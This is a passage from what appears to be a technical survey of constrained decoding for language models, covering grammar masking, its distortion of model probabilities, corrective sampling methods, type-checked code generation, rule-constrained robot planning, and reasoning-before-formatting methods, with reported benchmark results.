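- The constraint must admit the correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues call this soundness, but it is closer to what this field usually calls completeness. The shop's true-or-false schema breaks this condition when the message is about another shop.
- At every step, at least one allowed token must have a positive probability, so the engine must not lead the model into a dead end.
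- The comparison must hold the prompt and the reasoning fixed. If an engineer adds format instructions to the prompt when switching on the mask, the theorem does not cover the change, and Nguyen and colleagues' experiments attribute most reported losses of accuracy to differences of that sort. A constraint on the reasoning itself can help or harm, depending on which lines of reasoning it removes.

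### Weighting each token by what can follow

To sample exactly from the conditional distribution, a decoder would multiply the probability of each possible next token by the chance that the model, continuing freely from there, would end with a valid output. Park, Wang and colleagues call that chance expected future grammaticality. It is 1/16 if the first digit is 0, and 1 if the first digit is 1. The model gives each digit a probability of 1/2, so the products are 1/32 and 1/2, which scale to the correct 1/17 and 16/17. An ordinary mask in effect treats every chance above zero as 1.

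Nobody can compute this number exactly for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible continuation and the network gives different probabilities after each one. Dang and Ermon's exact method for diffusion models avoids the problem because those models predict all their blanks at once, separately for each position. For models that write from left to right, every practical correction is an approximation.

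Rejection sampling is the simplest method that gives the right distribution. It samples an output without a mask, discards it if it is invalid, and tries again. The expected number of attempts is 1/Z, which is about 1.9 for the binary strings and a million for a model that produces a valid record one time in a million.

ASAp, an algorithm by Park, Wang and colleagues, starts with masking and corrects its probabilities using its own samples. After each sample, it records how much probability the mask removed at each step and lowers its estimates of the chance that the model would finish the string grammatically. Once it has drawn 00000, its estimate for a first digit of 0 equals the true value, 1/16, and from then on it chooses that digit only one time in seventeen. The estimates never fall below the true values, and they converge on them as samples accumulate.

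ASAp can take a long time to converge. The team ran the model Mistral-7B for 2,000 samples on each of 36 problems. Fifteen asked for small programs that manipulate text, 15 for formulas over strings of bits, and 6 for the grammatical structure of a sentence. ASAp's average probabilities came closer to the target than masking's on the first two kinds of problem, but were slightly further from it on the third. On some problems, ASAp had hardly improved after 2,000 samples.

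ASAp produced correct bit-string formulas 38% more often than masking, but correct text programs 73% less often. On one text problem, ASAp was right in 1,588 samples and masking in 12. On another, which asked for a program that turns "Nancy FreeHafer" into "N.F.", ASAp was right in 69 samples and masking in 363. Here masking happened to be biased towards the most likely outcome. A perfect correction restores the model's own probabilities, so it improves accuracy only where those probabilities favour the right answer.

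*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp is slow because it has to sample an error before it can avoid it, which amounts to sampling without replacement. This works when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability. When the number of possible errors grows exponentially with output length, ASAp is about as slow as rejection sampling. A newer method, constrained adaptive rejection sampling (CARS), similarly records the dead ends it reaches and steers later samples away from them.

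### Running several outputs side by side

Another family of methods samples with masking and then corrects the probabilities with weights. Dividing p(z) by the masked probability of z gives the product of the feasible masses, which the engine already calculates when it rescales the tokens. Weighting every output by that product corrects the distortion. If ten masked samples are five copies of 00000 and five strings that start with 1, each copy of 00000 gets a weight of 1/16 and each of the others a weight of 1. The weighted share of 00000 is then (5/16) / (5 + 5/16) = 1/17.

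Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights while the outputs are still unfinished. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023) proposed it for language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. It takes about as much compute as beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial outputs at once. The program keeps a set of partial outputs, called particles, and repeats three operations. It extends each particle by one masked token, multiplies the particle's weight by the feasible mass, and draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights. Particles that start with 0 lose half their weight with each further digit, so copies of the particles that start with 1 soon replace most of them.

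Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, add checks that are too slow to run on every token in the vocabulary. For SQL, the check is whether each column belongs to the table named in the query. For inferring the goal of a plan, the check simulates a correct plan and tests whether the final state fits the goal that the model is writing. These checks run only on the tokens sampled for the particles, and their results affect the particles' weights. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 for 8-billion-parameter models run with ten particles. The score for molecules measures how much they resemble drugs, and the other two are accuracies.

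| Task | No constraint | Mask | Mask and weights | Mask, weights, checks and resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Molecule design | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Questions to SQL | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Applying the weights only to finished outputs, as in the third column of scores, adds about four points at most. Loula and colleagues conclude that the bias from masking may be less severe in tasks like these than in ordinary prose. Most of the improvement on goals and molecules comes from the extra checks, which use information that the grammar does not contain. The full method requires ten outputs' worth of generation instead of one, plus time for the checks, which rarely exceeded 30 milliseconds per token. The number of particles needed for a good approximation also grows exponentially with the divergence between the masked and exact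 distributions, so a badly matched grammar may need far more than ten.

Calculating the weights requires the feasible mass, and finding it by masking means checking every token. If the rule is a program that simulates a robot or runs a test, checking 100,000 tokens at each step is too slow. Lipkin and colleagues' method, adaptive weighted rejection sampling, checks only the tokens it draws. It draws a token from the unmasked probabilities, removes the token if it breaks the rule, and draws again until it finds an allowed one. The resulting token has exactly the same distribution as a masked draw.

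To estimate the feasible mass, the program keeps drawing in the same way until it finds a second allowed token. It then takes 1 minus the total probability of the tokens it rejected before the first allowed one, and divides by one more than the total number of rejections. Suppose a forbidden token has probability 0.7 and an allowed token has 0.3. With probability 0.09, the program draws the allowed token twice in a row and estimates 1. With probability 0.21, it draws the forbidden token between the two successes and estimates 0.5. With probability 0.70, it draws the forbidden token first and estimates 0.3 / 2 = 0.15. A single estimate can be far off, but the average is exactly 0.3, and sequential Monte Carlo only requires the average to be correct.

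The method needs few checks when the model tends to follow the rule, so it runs faster with better models. In tests on SQL, molecules, goals, text patterns and JSON, it typically needed orders of magnitude fewer checks than full masking. Lipkin and colleagues also report that it was more accurate and faster than the methods they compared it with.

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) applies Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a standard statistical technique, to constrained generation. MCMC needs only one output at a time, which it revises repeatedly. In the textbook version, the program starts with one valid output, proposes another, and accepts or rejects the replacement according to a rule that compares the two. If masking supplies the proposals, the rule depends on the ratio between the two outputs' products of feasible masses. The program always accepts a move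 from 00000 to a string that starts with 1, and accepts the reverse move one time in sixteen. In the long run it spends 1/17 of its time at 00000, which is the correct probability for that string. Each revision requires more generation, so the user has to choose how many to run.

### Learning the correction in advance

All these methods do extra work for every request, whereas Özgü and colleagues do it once for each grammar. An engine already tracks the parser's state and the lexer's state (the symbol it is partway through reading) while it computes the mask. Their tool, SHIM, feeds these states and each candidate token into a small statistical model, which predicts how likely the output is to end up valid. SHIM then multiplies each allowed token's probability by the prediction. In the first version of the paper, Özgü and colleagues give the ideal factors for the binary strings as 2/17 for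 a first digit of 0 and 32/17 for a first digit of 1, which change the masked probabilities from 1/2 each to 1/17 and 16/17.

The predictor is trained on 1,000 unconstrained outputs, with every token labeled by whether the finished output parsed. Fitting takes at most five minutes. On 12 of 14 grammars for bit-string formulas, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) came at least as close to the exact distribution as plain masking did. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. It was probably faster than masking because it avoided openings that force a long completion.

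ASAp was closer to the target than masking was on only three of the 14 grammars. Özgü and colleagues limited it to 100 samples because its computation grows with each one. On a full SQL grammar, it took about 84 minutes to produce one sample. In a smaller trial, MCMC was 2.4 to 20 times slower than SHIM per valid sample, and CARS rejected 44% to 62% of its attempts.

Özgü and colleagues measured how closely SHIM matches the model's own distribution and how fast it runs, but not whether the answers were correct. Their SQL test had only four queries, and plain masking remained best on one. SHIM's predictor is trained on the model's unconstrained outputs, so if almost none of them are valid, it has few positive examples to learn from.

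*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) changes the language model itself. In its example of the problem, the model gives most of its probability to "great" and "huge", but the grammar forbids both words. Greedy decoding then picks "real" from the improbable words that remain and produces "real disaster" instead of the correct output, "major success".

Their training method needs no correct answers. For each input, the model generates four candidates under the mask, three by sampling and one by beam search. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each candidate without the mask, since masked probabilities can make an unlikely string look likely, as they do with 00000. One score is the probability of the output given the input, and the other is the probability of the input given the output, which penalizes vague outputs that would fit any input. Training raises the probability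 of candidates that score better than the others, and a penalty keeps the model close to the original.

Tuccio and colleagues tested this with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on translating English into a written notation for sign language, sorting scientific abstracts into fields, and finding names in text. After training, greedy decoding under the mask improved by 9.8 points on average and took no more computation than before. The smallest model's translation score rose from 34.2 to 57.0 out of 100. Training with either reward alone could lower scores. With only the second, the largest model's score for finding names fell from 75.2 to 59.7.

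On translation, the trained 1-billion-parameter model scored 55.4, higher than two methods that generate about ten times as much text per answer. Weighting the samples scored 30.2 and full sequential Monte Carlo scored 23.6, both below the 33.9 that the untrained model reached with ordinary greedy decoding. The trained model tied with sequential Monte Carlo on names, but scored lower than weighted samples on abstracts, 40.0 to 44.2. Beam search on the untrained 8-billion-parameter model also scored higher than the trained one at finding names, 85.7 to 78.7, but took roughly three times as much computation to generate its answers.

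A new grammar requires a new training run. SHIM's fit takes only five minutes, but it also has to happen before the first request, so neither method suits an agent whose tools change with every request.

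## Enforcing types and domain rules during decoding

A grammar can't rule out most compilation errors in model-written code. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, measured this with six open models writing TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that gives values types such as number or string. On average, 6% of the compilation errors were syntax errors and 94% were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that needs a string. A context-free grammar can't prevent these type errors because it expands each phrase without regard to the surrounding text, so it can't track which variables exist or what types they have.

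### Checking an unfinished program

Compilers find type errors in finished programs, but constrained decoding needs a checker that can determine after every token whether the text so far can still become a program that compiles. In an example from Mündler and colleagues, the model is writing a function that tests whether a piece of text is a whole number. It has just written `parseInt(num`, but `num` holds a number and `parseInt` needs a string.

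| Next text | Grammar | Type checker | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | blocks | blocks | the bracket is still open |
| `ber` | allows | blocks | no variable has the name `number` |
| `()` | allows | blocks | a number is not a function |
| `, 10)` | allows | blocks | `num` is a number, not a string |
| `.toString()` | allows | allows | it turns the number into a string |

Without the checker, the model CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`. With it, the model wrote `.toString()`.

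The checker can't block `num` just because a number is the wrong type here, since `.toString()` may follow. It searches for a chain of operations that leads from the current type to the required type. For example, accessing `toString` on a number gives a function, and calling that function gives a string. Some chains never end, since functions have members that return further functions. The search therefore skips any type more complex than both the current type and the required type, unless that type leads to a basic type the search has not yet reached. If the search finds a chain, there is a valid way to finish the expression. If it finds none, the checker blocks the token, even though a chain may exist through the types it skipped.

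The checker is therefore sound but incomplete. It allows only output that can become a valid program, but it blocks some programs that the compiler would accept. Either property alone is trivial to achieve, soundness by blocking everything and completeness by blocking nothing.

A type checker that runs during decoding cannot easily reject every bad program while allowing every good one, because it has only the beginning of the program to check. TypeScript, for example, lets a program call a function that it defines further down. If the checker allows the call, the model may never write the definition or may write one with the wrong types, but blocking the call rules out many good programs. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, point out that a decoder could go back and change the earlier token, but the more often it does so, the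 closer it comes to generating whole programs and discarding the bad ones. Mündler and colleagues' checker blocks the call. It also does not support classes defined in the program or most imports.

*ChopChop* (2025) is a more general framework that lets users supply different rules of this kind. It represents all the programs that could follow from the text so far and checks whether any of them satisfies the rule. In its developers' tests on both type safety and program equivalence, it produced programs that met the rule more often than a syntax mask did.

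Checks like these are too slow to run on the whole vocabulary. When Mündler and colleagues tried this, every problem exceeded a five-minute limit. Their decoder instead checks only the tokens it draws, as adaptive weighted rejection sampling does. With the smallest model, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time. The median time per problem still rose by 39% on one benchmark and 52% on the other, using a checker written in unoptimized Python.

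### Two experiments with the same checker

Mündler and colleagues tested the checker on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems with automatic tests. When the models wrote programs from a description, compilation errors fell by 75% on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP. A perfect syntax mask would have removed 9% and 5% of the errors. In one problem, DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a loop that returns the largest divisor of a number but put nothing after it, so the function could end without returning a value. The checker prevented the function from ending there, and the model added `return 1`.

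The share of programs that passed their tests rose less. The average relative gain was 3.5% for programs written from a description, 5.0% for programs translated from Python, and 37% for repairs of programs that had failed to compile, where the models started from a much lower level.

Biagiola and colleagues ran the same checker with the same six models and got the opposite result. They generated about 104,000 programs at three temperatures, with ten runs for each setting. The table shows percentages for HumanEval at a temperature of 0.1.

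| Model | Passed tests, no checker | Passed tests, checker | Compiled, no checker | Compiled, checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7 | 32.0 | 91.8 | 90.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4 | 50.5 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 67.6 | 98.3 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3 | 72.3 | 98.1 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8 | 68.0 | 98.3 | 95.6 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3 | 46.5 | 92.6 | 94.9 |

The checker significantly lowered the share of correct programs in every setting except Gemma 2 2B and CodeLlama on HumanEval at a temperature of 1, where the difference was not significant. It helped the weakest models write programs that compile, especially at high temperatures, but these programs were often wrong.

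A sound type checker can reduce the number of programs that compile because its guarantee covers only programs that the model finishes. With the checker on, 2% to 4% of these HumanEval runs hit the 1,000-token limit, and 1% to 4% hit the 300-second limit. Without it, almost none did. The checker also crashed on some programs. Of the ten points Qwen lost, 7.2 came from additional programs that did not compile and 2.8 from additional programs that compiled but failed their tests.

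The two results differ because the researchers used the checker differently. Mündler and colleagues first generated each program without the checker and kept it if it compiled. If it didn't, they generated a replacement with the checker, in order to imitate a checker that supports all of TypeScript. A program that doesn't compile can't pass any test, so replacing it can't reduce the share of correct programs. Biagiola and colleagues applied the checker to every program, including those that the model would have written correctly without it. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval at a temperature of 1, the share of correct programs rose from 79.6% to 81.8% in Mündler and colleagues' experiment and fell from 81.5% to 74.7% in Biagiola and colleagues'. Part of the gain may also come from the second attempt itself, which the unconstrained runs did not get.

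An engineer with an incomplete checker should therefore use it as a fallback, to regenerate programs that fail to compile. In Mündler and colleagues' experiments, 36 of the programs that Qwen wrote from descriptions across both benchmarks failed to compile. When Qwen regenerated them with the checker on, 21 compiled, and 15 of those passed their tests.

### How an incomplete constraint causes errors

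One HumanEval problem is to count the even and odd palindromes (numbers that read the same in both directions) up to a given number. Without the checker, Gemma 2 2B wrote the main function first and had it call `isPalindrome`, which it defined underneath, as is ordinary and correct in TypeScript.

With the checker on, the model could write `is` but not `isPalindrome`, because no function of that name existed yet. Masking then shifted the blocked probability to names that the model had given very little probability. The model wrote `isNaN`, a built-in test for whether a value is not a number. Further down, it tried to write the missing logic in a helper named `isN`, which it never called. The program compiled but gave the wrong answer. In other cases, the model repeated the same text after the forced `isNaN` until it reached a limit.

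The checker often rejects programs that compile. Biagiola and colleagues collected 4,231 compilable HumanEval programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without the checker, and the checker rejected 982 of them (23%). Nguyen and colleagues proved that masking can't lower the chance of a correct answer, but their proof requires a constraint that allows the correct answer, so it doesn't apply here.

Biagiola and colleagues explain the harm with three sets of programs. The model language contains the programs the model produces with more than a negligible probability, the target language contains those the compiler accepts, and the constrained language contains those the constraint allows. The harm comes from programs in both the model language and the target language but not in the constrained language. For example, a constraint that allows only Java 8 is incomplete for Java 25, but it does no harm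 to a model that learned only Java 8.

The models' probabilities support this explanation. At a temperature of 0.1, the models assigned significantly lower probability to programs written under the checker on an average of 22% of problems. For Gemma 2 2B, the probabilities were nearly identical on problems where both methods found a correct program.

One remedy is to fine-tune the model. Biagiola and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 32B, using the problems where fewer than a tenth of the models' programs had passed the checker. The reward was 1 if a program passed the checker and 0 otherwise. After training, Qwen's share of correct HumanEval programs rose from 72.3% to 77.6% with the checker and stayed at 82% without it. On MBPP, its share with the checker rose from 70.1% to 76.3%, against 80.1% without it. Gemma's two HumanEval scores became nearly equal, but mostly because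 its score without the checker fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. The reward did not depend on whether a program was correct, so it also favoured programs like the one with `isNaN`. The training and test problems came from the same benchmarks, so the gains would probably be smaller on new problems.

The other remedy is to make the constraint complete, which is possible for simple languages. Biagiola and colleagues tested this with TOML, a configuration file format in which a line such as `foo = 1` sets a value. The models turned 100 descriptions into TOML files, ten times each. One constraint was a complete grammar, and each of the others was the same grammar with one feature removed. The table gives the percentage of files that exactly matched the reference.

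| Constraint | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No optional spaces | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| No space before `=` | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

In relative terms, the complete grammar raised the smallest model's score by 54% and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 2.5%. It made no difference to the largest model, which almost never made syntax errors. Forbidding the space before the equals sign cut the largest model's score by 97%, and nearly all its runs hit the time or token limit. In TOML, `foo= 1` and `foo = 1` mean the same, but models probably write the space on almost every line, so the grammar repeatedly forces them to write something they otherwise wouldn't. Forbidding comments didn't lower scores, probably because the models had little reason to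 write any. The harm seems to depend on how often models use the forbidden feature, not on how much it matters to the language.

Biagiola and colleagues recommend making a constraint sound first, so that every finished output obeys the rules, and then reducing its incompleteness. Their TOML results favour the opposite order. The complete grammar is unsound because it lets a file define the same key twice. Without a constraint, 102 of the 1,000 files that Qwen2.5 32B wrote were invalid, and 66 of those repeated a key. With the grammar, 66 files were still invalid. An ordinary parser finds such errors immediately, but no later check can recover a good program that the constraint blocked. If software can check the finished output and try again, a complete constraint followed by that check is usually better. Soundness during generation matters more when the system can't retract an output.

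### Domain rules and search

A type checker enforces the same rules on every program, but other rules depend on the task. In Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle, an arm rearranges stacks of blocks and can pick up a block only when its hand is empty. *SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2026) expresses such rules as answer set grammars. These combine a context-free grammar, logical conditions attached to its expansion rules, and background facts such as where each block stands.

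The simplest example is a string of a's, then b's, then c's, in equal numbers. A context-free grammar can enforce the order but not the equal counts. In the answer set grammar, each group of letters carries a count, and a condition rejects any parse in which the counts differ. During generation, the decoder keeps every partial parse that fits the text so far, and a logic solver determines which next tokens can extend at least one of them.

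A plan can obey every rule of Blocksworld and never reach the goal, for example by picking up and putting down the same block over and over. Albinhassan and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search to find plans that reach the goal, because putting the goal into the grammar would require a new grammar for every puzzle. The program tries a valid token, lets the model finish the plan under the rules, scores the result, and uses the score to decide which branch to try next. A valid plan that reaches the goal scores 1. Any other plan gets a penalty that grows with its estimated distance from the goal. The rules leave between 1 and 15 options at each step, so the search can go deep without discarding branches that might contain the solution.

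Albinhassan and colleagues ran 50 puzzles with each combination of rules and search to separate their effects. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no constraint | 0 | 30 |
| Greedy decoding, grammar only | 0 | 30 |
| Greedy decoding, rules | 6 | 40 |
| Best of many samples, rules | 56 | 90 |
| Tree search, no constraint | 12 | 46 |
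| Tree search, rules | 76 | 98 |

With the rules enforced, every plan was valid, but the small model's first plan solved only 6% of the puzzles. Search without the rules also did poorly, because much of the search went to plans that broke them. On the full set of 600 puzzles, SEM-CTRL solved 74.0% with the 1-billion-parameter model and 96.8% with the 70-billion one, compared with 98.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model. SEM-CTRL generated 589 tokens per puzzle against o4-mini's 1,545, but checking the rules took 36 seconds per puzzle. For the letter strings and similar tasks, which have deeper parses, the checks took 123 seconds.

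Pyperplan, an ordinary planning program that can solve Blocksworld puzzles without a language model, estimates the distance from the goal. The gap between the two Llama models shows that the language model does guide the search, but a planner alone could probably do as well on these puzzles. The method also needs a way to score finished outputs, which most writing tasks lack. For extracting data into JSON, Albinhassan and colleagues turned off the search and enforced only a grammar, which gave the same result as XGrammar.

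### Rules for a robot's plan

In the *Meta-Ctrl* experiments on household robots, a constraint on a robot's plan must keep track of the state of the room. For example, the robot has to open the dishwasher before it can put a mug inside. A single automaton that tracked both the spelling of the actions and the state of every object would need about 350 million states for a typical task, and the calculation would take 107 terabytes of memory. Meta-Ctrl instead uses one automaton for the token constraint and another for the action constraint, which tracks what the robot is holding, what is open and which goals it has met. Together they need about 57,000 states and less than 2 gigabytes of memory.

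Unlike SEM-CTRL, Meta-Ctrl includes the goal in the automaton, which it builds separately for each task. Instead of searching, it weights each token by the estimated chance of a valid ending, as ASAp and SHIM do for grammars. It estimates that chance with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences that is simple enough for a program to add up the probabilities of all valid endings. A poor estimate can make the plan worse but can't make it break the rules, because a token with no valid ending always gets a probability of zero.

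The researchers tested each part of the system with Llama 3 8B in two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The table gives the percentage of plans that achieved their goal.

| Method | VirtualHome | BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 21.3 | 10 |
| Model with a syntax mask | 1.4 | 12 |
| Classical planner, no language model | 47.2 | 13 |
| Search through the automata, no language model | 83.8 | 31 |
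| Model with both automata as masks | 81.7 | 33 |
| Model with both automata and the estimate | 90.4 | 34 |

With only a syntax mask, 97.3% of the VirtualHome plans ran without an error, but almost none achieved anything, because the model took the shortest well-formed ending.

The planner, Fast Downward, used the benchmark's full description of the actions and their effects, which contains more information than the automata. It solved nearly every problem as described, but many of its plans failed in the simulators because the description, or the language in which it states goals, did not fully match the simulators. A planner relies only on its description, so any mistake there carries over into the plan.

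A simple search through Meta-Ctrl's automata, with no language model, also beat this planner by a wide margin, so most of the advantage came from rules that matched the simulators better. The planner's failure is therefore not strong evidence for language models. The language model and the estimate together added about seven points in VirtualHome and three in BEHAVIOR. On a second BEHAVIOR task, which was to list intermediate goals in order, the search without a language model scored 52% and the full system 36%.

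Replacing the trained estimate with one that treats all actions as equally likely made little difference, and slightly improved the score on some tasks. Some tasks require actions that the model hardly ever writes on its own, such as plugging in an appliance, and a faithful estimate penalizes those steps. The simpler version needs no training, so moving it to newer models took fewer than 100 changed lines of code. With it, Qwen3-8B's score in VirtualHome rose from 50.8% to 90.7%.

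Meta-Ctrl does much less for BEHAVIOR because BEHAVIOR's prompts leave out most of what the rules need. VirtualHome prompts list each object's properties, such as whether it opens or has a plug, which let a program derive 82% of the conditions that actions must meet, compared with 24% for BEHAVIOR. Meta-Ctrl fills the gap with a public classification of objects and a few general rules. Like the TypeScript checker, these constraints are incomplete and reject some valid output, including 17 of the benchmark's 100 reference plans. For example, one rule treats buckets as having no lid, but some reference plans open them. A knowledge graph with missing facts can block correct answers in the same way. When its rules make a task impossible, Meta-Ctrl drops them and enforces only the syntax.

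Llama 3 8B with Meta-Ctrl scored higher than a larger model, Claude Opus 4.8, in VirtualHome (90.4% to 87.9%), but far lower than another, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in BEHAVIOR (34% to 84%). Rules can make up for a weak model when they contain most of the knowledge the task requires, but otherwise the model has to supply the rest.

The researchers also ran the system on a real robot arm, with three tasks and 20 attempts at each. All 60 plans were valid, compared with three for the unconstrained model. The arm succeeded in 16 to 18 of the 20 attempts at each task, and the failures came from misidentified objects and bad grasps. The automaton starts from what the camera detects, so a plan can satisfy every rule and still fail if a closed container is detected as open.

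## Reasoning first and enforcing the format afterwards

Applying the mask from the first token can keep the model from reasoning before it answers. Several methods let the model write freely first and apply the mask only to the last part of the output, which another program has to read.

### Drafts

The simplest of these methods is two-pass generation. The model first answers the question in ordinary text, and then the same model or another one turns that text into the required format in a second call. If the second call relies on an instruction alone, the result can still be malformed. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter model extract final answers from the text of smaller models. On a puzzle about the last letters of words, between 87% and 96% of the extracted answers had the right form. In logs from an earlier study of medical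 diagnosis, they found that the extracting model sometimes put the diagnosis inside a conversational sentence, which made it hard for a program to read.

Reddy and colleagues therefore mask the second call. In their method, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, a model first writes a draft in any form it likes. The same model, or a smaller one, then receives the question and the draft and writes the record under an ordinary token mask. The draft adds to the context but doesn't change which tokens the mask allows.

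The earlier equation, 3(2x − 1) = 81, takes three steps to solve. Dividing by 3 gives 2x − 1 = 27, adding 1 gives 2x = 28, and halving gives x = 14. The masked model could not write these steps, and it wrongly answered 27, with a probability of 0.46. Its other candidates included 28, 84 and 6, which also come from the calculation, because 2x is 28 and multiplying out the bracket gives 6x = 84. The model seems to have found correct intermediate values but stopped before reaching the answer. With a draft in the context, the probability of 14 was close to 1.

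Reddy and colleagues attribute this to feasible mass, which was close to zero for the record's first tokens when the model wrote no draft. After a finished solution, the opening brace is a likely next token, so the mask has little effect. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a draft raised the average feasible mass of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.46 to 0.82.

They support the explanation with a bound. If scores run from 0 to 1 and invalid outputs score 0, masking can change the model's average score by at most the square root of half the projection tax. The bound is uninformative once the tax passes 2, because it then exceeds 1, the largest change possible. In the refund record, three steps alone contributed more than 8 to the tax.

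Feasible mass is probably only part of the explanation, because every valid record opens with the same tokens. The draft also puts the number 14 in the context, where the model can copy it. Reddy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between a draft's feasible mass and the correctness of the final record. But among the six models they compared, the two whose feasible mass rose most on MATH500 gained the least accuracy, 6 points each, while the other four gained between 11 and 20.

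### Results with drafts

The tests covered models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and four datasets: GSM8K, GSM-Symbolic, FOLIO and MATH500. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and GSM-Symbolic replaces their numbers with variables, so the answer is a formula. FOLIO asks for translations of English statements into formal logic. An output counted only if it was both valid and correct. The average score across all models and datasets rose from 32.9% with a mask alone to 43.5% with a draft and a mask. The table gives percentages for two of the datasets, and its last column shows the accuracy of the drafts regardless of format.

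| Model size | GSM8K, mask | GSM8K, draft and mask | MATH500, mask | MATH500, draft and mask | MATH500, draft alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 15.2 | 39.0 | 6.0 | 19.8 | 24.6 |
| 1.5B | 49.4 | 73.9 | 15.0 | 38.2 | 45.6 |
| 3B | 73.2 | 84.5 | 33.4 | 46.8 | 54.2 |
| 7B | 81.6 | 91.3 | 43.6 | 52.8 | 71.4 |
| 8B | 80.9 | 83.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| 14B | 86.4 | 95.2 | 47.6 | 58.6 | 76.0 |

Unlike the record in the equation example, the records for these two datasets had a list of steps before the answer, so the masked model could reason before answering. It still did worse. In one problem about infinite sums, it wrote correctly formatted steps, but one relied on a false identity, and the final formula was wrong. The free draft for the same problem was correct.

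Part of the gain comes from writing more text. When both methods were limited to a total of 600 tokens on MATH500, with half for the draft, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's gain fell from 23 points to 3.4. This comparison puts the method at a disadvantage because 300 tokens is too short a draft for many of these problems, but an engineer with a tight token limit should expect gains closer to 3.4 points than to 23.

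The model that writes the record can be smaller than the one that writes the draft. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the drafts and a 1.5-billion-parameter model turned them into records, the pair scored about 91% on GSM8K. A single 14-billion-parameter model scored 86.4% with masking and 91.1% when the prompt told it to write JSON and no mask was applied.

The program can also sample several drafts and keep the record with the highest feasible mass. With five drafts, a majority vote scored higher than this method, 50.0% to 47.0%, for the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH500.

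### What a model can compute without writing anything down

In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) argue that a format with no room for reasoning limits which problems a model can solve, however well it is trained. Their example is reachability, the problem of deciding whether a set of one-way links between points contains a path from point s to point t. The answer is yes or no, so a grammar for it may allow only the tokens 0 and 1. The model must then give its answer in the first token, after a single run of the network.

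Earlier work showed that a single run of a network with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. As the input gets longer, the circuit may get wider, within limits, but the number of gates between input and output stays the same.

Adding and multiplying long numbers are in TC⁰. Following a path of unknown length probably isn't, because each step depends on where the previous one led. Reachability is among the hardest problems in NL, the class of problems that a program can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. If a model could answer reachability questions of every size with its first token, TC⁰ would contain all of NL, and complexity theorists widely believe that it doesn't. The same argument covers any grammar with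 a finite list of outputs, because the longest output has a fixed number of tokens, and a fixed number of model runs still amounts to a circuit of fixed depth.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit, because a network with a fixed number of layers can imitate any Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, by writing one token for each step the machine takes. Banerjee and colleagues therefore extend the grammar so that an output consists of reasoning followed by an answer in the original format. They prove that for any Turing machine, some model can carry out the machine's computation under such a grammar and end with a valid answer. These results are consistent with the proof that masking cannot lower the chance of a correct answer, because that proof assumes the reasoning stays the same, whereas the short format prevents the reasoning.

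The theorem has limited bearing on everyday failures, because it concerns inputs that grow without limit and so can't show that any one small question is too hard. Solving 3(2x − 1) = 81 and counting the days in the refund case take only arithmetic, which is well within TC⁰. The answer 27 therefore reflects what that particular model learned. The theorem also covers only finite grammars, whereas a record with a free-text field before the answer has infinitely many valid forms. It assumes, too, that the precision of the network's numbers grows slowly with the length of the input. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) points out that theorems of this kind are sensitive to such assumptions.

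### Switching the mask on partway

The CRANE method uses a single call. Instructions and examples in the prompt show the model how to put formulas between the marks `<<` and `>>`. The program then does the following:

1. It lets the model write freely until `<<` appears.
2. It masks every token that would break the grammar for formulas.
3. When `>>` appears, it removes the mask and returns to step 1.

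The mask may go on and off many times in one answer, because models also put intermediate calculations between the marks.

One GSM-Symbolic problem asks what a customer pays to hire a vehicle when some hours are free, the first paid hour has one price, and each later hour costs a multiple of that price. When a mask constrained the output from the start, the model wrote a valid formula that included a charge for the free hours. When the model reasoned freely with no mask, its formula had the right structure but used a function that doesn't exist. With CRANE, the formula was valid and correct.

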